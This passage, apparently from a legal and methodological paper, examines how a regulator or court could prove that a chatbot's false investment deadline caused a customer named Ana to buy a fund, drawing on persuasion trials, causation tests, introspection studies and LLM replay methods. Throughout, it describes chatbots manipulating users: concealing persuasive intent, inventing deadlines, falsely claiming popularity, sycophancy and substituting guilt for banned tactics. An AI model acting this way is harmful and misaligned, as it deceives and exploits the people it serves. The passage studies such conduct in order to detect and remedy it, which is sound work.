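One instruction can also change several things at once. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system promoted sponsored products. The persuasion rate was 55.5% when participants saw a "Sponsored" label and knew that the system would promote some products, and 40.7% when the researchers told the model to conceal its persuasive intent. The instruction to conceal may have made the model push the products less, which is a more plausible explanation than secrecy making people harder to persuade.

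The same instruction also doesn't have the same effect on every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a simple instruction to persuade people with one that also told the model to use facts, and found that the effect of this addition varied by model. A company's trial on last year's model may therefore reveal little about the one its customers use now.

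Scripted turns are the cleanest remedy. The researchers write the sentence about the deadline themselves and insert it at a fixed point, while the other group sees a neutral sentence of similar length. Before that point, the chatbot writes its messages the same way for both groups. Its later replies can still differ, so the researchers may need to script those as well or measure the decision immediately. Scripting also prevents the chatbot from choosing when to mention the deadline, which may account for much of a real chatbot's persuasiveness. Alternatively, the chatbot can write freely while software removes the manipulative passages before the customer sees them.

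Conversation length matters because customers may respond to the amount of attention they get. Watkins and Newbold cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier trials) in which therapies clearly outperformed placebo treatments that differed in structure, such as in the number and length of sessions, but had a negligible advantage over placebos with the same structure. If a chatbot without the deadline also has shorter conversations, a trial could mistake the effect of length for the effect of urgency.

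Researchers should also record which tactics the chatbot used in every arm, not only whether it obeyed the instruction about urgency. Counting all the tactics would show that guilt had increased when urgency disappeared. In the petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated after the conversation how strongly they had experienced each psychological effect the strategies were meant to produce. Individual strategies mostly produced their intended effects, and the combined strategy produced nearly all of the effects.

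Discarding conversations in which the chatbot disobeyed can bias the comparison. If it breaks the rule mainly with customers who hesitate, discarding those conversations leaves one group with fewer hesitant people than the other. The researchers should keep everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned. They can then estimate the effect on people who actually received the technique, as Velez and colleagues did for covert political arguments, but only if the instruction changed nothing else that affects the outcome. That condition fails when the chatbot substitutes another technique that also influences the customer.

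For point (a), the comparison is unfair if the chatbot replaces the deadline with another manipulative tactic, such as guilt. But if it replaces the deadline with a better explanation of the fund, the company could lawfully have run that version, so the comparison may be fair even though it does not isolate the effect of urgency.

### Bavli's factorial test

American discrimination law often deals with decisions that had more than one sufficient reason. Bavli (2021), in *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law*, proposes combining factorial reasoning with the NESS test, under which a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

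In Bavli's example, Monica's employer promotes Jerry instead of her and says that he was better qualified. Suppose the employer would promote a strongly qualified man but not a strongly qualified woman, and would promote nobody weakly qualified. If Monica was weakly qualified, her sex fails the but-for test, because a man with her qualifications would not have been promoted either. Bavli would also ask what would have happened if she had been strongly qualified. Her sex would then have made the difference, so he counts it as a cause.

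Bavli presents the but-for test as one comparison among several in a two-by-two table. Suppose two fires reach a lodge together and either would have destroyed it. The effect of the first fire is 0 with the second fire present and 1 without it, so the average effect is 0.5. If a factor can only push the outcome in one direction, an average above zero means that the factor made a difference in at least one row of the table, and Bavli treats this as essentially equivalent to the NESS test. He prefers this approach to the existing alternative in discrimination law, under which juries decide whether bias was a "motivating factor", because he thinks that test leaves them to rely on intuition.

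The evidence about chatbots would be better than the evidence about employers. A jury has to infer what Monica's employer would have done with a different candidate, and Bavli leaves those entries in the table as question marks. A chatbot company can test all four versions on its customers. But the experiment would only give percentages for groups, so some entries in Ana's own table would still be unknown.

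The choice of test would greatly change the result. Of every 62 customers who invest after hearing both facts and urgency, urgency passes the but-for test for only two, so the probability that it caused a randomly chosen investor's decision is about 3%. Under Bavli's comparison, urgency counts as a cause if it makes a difference in at least one row of the table. Under the no-backlash assumption, it does so for 35 to 37 of the 62, and the probability is 56% to 60%.

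But that comparison ignores timing. If the facts had already persuaded someone when the deadline appeared, the deadline did not cause their decision, even though it would have worked without the facts. Bavli recognises this and excludes bias as a cause if something else had already determined the outcome, for instance because there was no open position. With this exclusion, the probability for a random investor could be between 3% and 60%, depending on how many had made up their minds before they heard about the deadline.

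His rule for identifying these cases does not transfer well to persuasion. Under the rule, a factor is decisive if it was sufficient for the outcome and the alleged cause could not have affected that factor. Ana's friend recommended the fund before she opened the chatbot, so nothing the chatbot wrote could change that. If the recommendation was sufficient, the rule seems to clear the company. Yet Ana was still undecided when she read about the deadline. If there is no open position, the outcome is settled before anyone considers a candidate, but Ana still had to weigh her friend's recommendation.

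The wording of point (a) is a further obstacle. American statutes prohibit discrimination "because of" characteristics such as sex or age. The US Supreme Court has read those words in the age discrimination statute as requiring but-for causation, but Bavli argues that such language leaves room for his broader test. Point (a) leaves much less room, because it specifies a decision that people "would not have otherwise taken". An authority could still use a factorial trial if it followed the European Commission, which reads the provision more loosely and accepts proof that a system is capable of distorting decisions. The 35-point rise when urgency is used alone is better evidence of that capability than the 2-point fall when the company removes it.

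## Evidence about a single user

Ana or an authority needs evidence about Ana herself to show that the deadline changed her decision, and not only the decisions of some customers in a trial. She can say what she would have done, the company has a transcript of what she typed, and an engineer can rerun the conversation without the deadline.

### Ana's own account

Suppose Ana testifies that she would have kept her money in the bank. A court may not believe her, because she wants to recover the €8,000 she lost. The judges in *Canterbury v. Spence* distrusted patients' testimony for a similar reason. A patient who is now paralysed may sincerely believe that she would have refused the operation if warned, because she knows how it turned out. A regulator could reduce this problem by questioning investors before the price has moved. But even people with nothing to gain are often wrong about why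 they chose something.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a classic study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

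People also credit influences that had no effect. In another study, students read an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said that it increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

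Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their reactions by judging what would plausibly cause them, which an outsider can do just as well. On this theory, people's explanations are accurate when the real cause was noticeable and plausible. The deadline was both, so if it changed Ana's decision, she will probably say so. But she may say so just as readily if it changed nothing, since a midnight deadline is a very plausible reason for a hurried transfer. Conversely, she may deny that a hidden technique, such as contacting her when she is tired, influenced her even if it did.

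Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reply to the stocking study, argues that sceptics confuse introspection about the process of deciding with knowledge of what caused the decision. If so, Ana may know that she was worrying about midnight as she filled in the form. That would help her under the English rule for fraud, but she could not tell from it what she would have done without the worry.

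People will explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. When they didn't notice, they explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones, and some cited features that only the rejected face had.

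*Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) applied the same method to decisions about investments and pensions, which matter more than choosing a face. Among the responses of people who missed a switch, 20% implied a significant change of preference, but 62% were consistent with what the person had originally wanted. Testimony about a financial choice therefore has some value, even from someone who has lost track of what she chose.

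### Remembering an earlier opinion

Ana also has to remember what she thought before in order to say that the chatbot changed her mind. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views and then moved towards the position they had defended. When asked what they had believed a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. People in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

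An AI writing assistant can have a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. But only about 20% of people who disagreed with their assistant, and 34% of those who agreed with it, thought it had affected their argument.

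The researchers also asked participants at the end what they had believed before the task, and even these answers leaned slightly towards the assistant's side. If the chatbot gradually won Ana over, she might therefore testify, honestly but wrongly, that she had liked the fund all along, and that mistake would help the company.

### What the transcript can show

The transcript records what Ana wrote before she had lost any money or had reason to blame the chatbot. The most useful entry would be a statement of what she intended to do, written just before the deadline appeared. In the easy version of her story, what she typed is good evidence that her friend's recommendation and the figures together had not persuaded her. It is weaker evidence about whether reasons she had not yet heard, such as an answer about fees, would have persuaded her later that evening.

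Some customers also say no as a bargaining tactic or to end a conversation. The company can measure how well a typed refusal predicts a customer's decision by counting how many customers who send one invest anyway when they aren't then given a deadline.

The next question is when she changed her mind. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 argue with people, who rated their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their belief. The rest changed theirs sharply at first and then partly reverted.

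Ordinary chatbots do not ask customers to rate a fund after every message, so we have to infer Ana's opinion from what she typed. Moore and colleagues also warn that repeated questions can change people's answers. Ana's opinion may also be a poor guide to her actions. In the second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the strategies that people said taught them more also changed their opinions more (a correlation of 0.85), but learning had no statistically significant correlation with signing (−0.16). A message in which Ana writes more favorably about the fund therefore does not show when she became willing to pay.

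Even an exact time would not identify the cause. Say Ana refuses at 8.50. At 8.52 the chatbot mentions the deadline and, in the same message, answers her question about withdrawal fees. At 8.55 her friend texts her, praising the fund again, and at nine o'clock she invests. The deadline, the answer about fees or the text could have led her to invest, and the transcript does not include the text. She may also have spent the ten minutes thinking about the return figures. If the chatbot mentions deadlines only to customers who already sound close to buying, the deadline may even be a sign that she was changing her mind anyway.

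A tactic can appear throughout a conversation without being what persuades people. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with an AI system about the merits of feminism. The system nearly always accommodated people socially, a form of sycophancy. This affected how they experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions. Someone who read only one transcript might easily have blamed the sycophancy for any change in that person's opinion.

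That result does not prove that sycophancy is harmless, since a tactic used in almost every conversation leaves few conversations without it for comparison. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* had the same problem. Its shopping chatbots strongly praised nearly every promoted book, and the researchers suggest that this is why they found no link between praise and people's choices.

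### After she learns the truth

Suppose Ana discovers the next morning that the fund has no closing date. It would be risky to infer from an immediate sale that only the deadline made her buy, or from her keeping the fund that she wanted it anyway.

The shopping experiment came close to testing this. Participants chose an e-book and decided whether to keep it or take $1 instead. They then learned which books the chatbot had promoted and could decide again. When the chatbot actively tried to persuade people, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with 26.8% when it only listed promoted books first. Persuasion therefore made the difference for at least 56% (34.4/61.2) of those in the persuasion group who chose a promoted book. Yet only 22.3% of that group had noticed any bias. Learning which books were promoted reduced the share of participants who kept their book by only about 5 percentage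 points, from roughly a third.

We can't tell exactly how many of the keepers had chosen differently because of the persuasion. But people kept their books at similar rates whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them, so many of the keepers probably had. They could also trade the book only for a dollar, not for the book they would otherwise have picked, so keeping it showed only that they valued it at more than a dollar. Ana might likewise keep the fund because selling takes effort or means admitting a mistake.

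If a user sells a fund she bought from a chatbot, she may be selling because she discovered that the chatbot lied to her. She might still have bought the fund from an honest chatbot, so the sale doesn't show that the lie caused her to buy it.

Regret is also ambiguous evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found users who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Such regret is good evidence that someone no longer identifies with a decision, but people also regret things they would have done anyway. A lack of regret doesn't show much either, because users gave above-average ratings to conversations that the researchers flagged as likely to distort their beliefs, values or actions. The study mostly measured the potential for such distortion,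 since a transcript often doesn't show what a user values or goes on to do.

### Replaying the chatbot's side

An engineer can restart the conversation from just before the deadline and let it continue without one. But the chatbot could have given many different replies, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and then picks one at random.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, asks what such a model would have written in response to a different prompt. His basic answer is to run it on the new prompt and treat each output as one it might have produced originally. If *x* and *y* are the actual prompt and reply, *x*\* is the altered prompt and *y*\* is a possible reply to it, then

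P\*(Y\* = *y*\* | Y = *y*, X = *x*, X\* = *x*\*) = P(Y = *y*\* | X = *x*\*).

The actual reply *y* does not appear on the right-hand side, so knowing what the chatbot wrote adds no information about what it would have written after the altered prompt. Other researchers use a method that favours new replies resembling the actual one. Beckers argues that this answers the narrower question of what the model might have written if its reply had stayed close to the original. The choice resembles the earlier one between reusing Ana's random number for the imagined evening and drawing a new one.

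For Ana's case, simple reruns seem better, because the reply most similar to an invented deadline may also hurry her. In an earlier example, 30% of people like her invested if the chatbot moved on to the next question, 24% if it said that the fund stays open, and 39% if it falsely claimed that thousands had joined. If reruns produce these replies 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the average investment rate is 30%. It falls to 28% if we discard the false claim, as the baseline requires. The engineer can report this average and the range of rates behind it, but can't say which reply Ana would have read.

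### Comparing the edit with neutral edits

If another language model plays Ana in the replay, it may change its decision merely because the wording has changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. It changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence in each question. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

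An edit that changes the feature a researcher is studying also changes some of the wording. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing its effect with that of neutral edits that change about as much text. When they applied this method to an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method can still detect real effects, such as clear gender bias when models classified people's occupations from their biographies.

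In Ana's case, an engineer could delete the deadline in 100 replays, reword a sentence about fees in another 100, and record the direction of each change in the simulated Ana's decision. Suppose deleting the deadline changes her decision 15 times, making her stay out 13 times and invest twice, while rewording the sentence changes it 14 times, seven in each direction. The deadline then has a net effect of 11 decisions in 100 and the rewording has none, a difference that the total number of changes would hide.

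Counting decisions can also miss a change in their probability. If the simulated Ana's chance of investing falls from 95% to 85%, her most likely decision stays the same even though the deadline had an effect. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on probabilities detect effects much better than counts of changed answers.

### Who can stand in for Ana?

Most simulated users are language models told to behave like people, and they are not very good at it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 real people. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they failed to reproduce some real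 user behaviors and showed some that real users don't.

Moore and colleagues found that ordinary simulated users changed their beliefs more in response to a crude persuader, which only repeated that a claim was true or false, than in response to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, a simulated user's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3% to 92% after bare assertions but stayed at 3% after real arguments. A simulated Ana who responded this way might invest simply because the chatbot recommends the fund. The deadline would then seem unnecessary to her decision, even if the real Ana would not have invested without it.

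They also built a better simulator, which keeps track of a network of related beliefs and adjusts them after each message. Another language model scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for how humanlike they were, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for an ordinary simulator. But its average error in reproducing specific people's beliefs was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary simulator and 0.151 for comparing each person with others who had similar starting beliefs. This was a small test on one topic, and the differences are too slight to rank the methods. Still, it suggests that replaying Ana's conversation with similar people may not predict her decision any better than a simulation does.

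The company could adjust a simulator until it reproduced the results of a real trial. The simulator could still be wrong about Ana, because simulators with different mixtures of moved and repelled customers could all match the same results.

### Combining the evidence with group rates

Each of these kinds of evidence is weak by itself, but an authority can combine it with trial results for similar customers. Nisbett and Wilson combined people's own accounts with experimental results in a similar way. They had students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. The pairs raised the rate of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. For each expected answer, the researchers used a comparison group to estimate how many students the pairs had influenced. They then took the number of students who reported this influence and divided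 it by the estimate.

The result, called an awareness ratio, ranged from 0 to 244%. At 244%, far more students reported an influence than the pairs had apparently influenced. Even if every influenced student reported it, only 41% of the reports (100 in 244) could be correct.

We can apply the same reasoning to Ana. If the deadline repels nobody in the 60% and 45% trial, it moved 15 of every 60 investors and the other 45 were already convinced. Suppose that 30 of the 60 say they would not have invested without it. The awareness ratio is 200%, and the survey is compatible with every row of this table:

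| Moved investors who blame the deadline | Already convinced investors who blame it | Chance that an investor who blames it was moved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0% | 67% | 0% |

Without Ana's testimony, the chance that the deadline moved her is 25%. Her testimony can raise it to 50% at most, and adds nothing if investors who were already convinced blame the deadline as often as those it moved. The last row is possible but hard to believe. We can't tell from the survey which row is right, because nobody knows which investors the deadline moved.

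Her hesitation may be more informative. In the earlier example, 50% of hesitant customers invested with the deadline and 10% without it, so the deadline changed the decisions of at least 80% of the hesitant customers who invested when given one. If the transcript shows that Ana belongs to that group, the authority can start from 80% instead of 25%, but it must not then count her refusal again as separate evidence. Her later testimony isn't fully independent either, since she may be reasoning from her memory of having refused.

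The authority could narrow the group further, for instance to customers of Ana's age with similar savings who refused in similar words. This group would be more like her but smaller. With only 40 people in each arm of the trial, the 95% confidence interval for the 40-point difference would run from about 22 to 58 points.

Even a large, carefully matched group can be misleading if the transcript omits something important. Suppose the 10 hesitant customers in 100 who would invest without the deadline are those whose friends' recommendations would have been enough. The deadline then changed the decisions of 40 of the 50 customers who invest with it, all except the 10 with such a friend. The 80% rate is correct for a hesitant investor picked at random, but if Ana is one of the 10, the deadline did not change her decision. The authority could ask customers about their friends and run a separate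 trial on those with a recommendation, but it would still have to find out whether the recommendation Ana received would have been enough for her.
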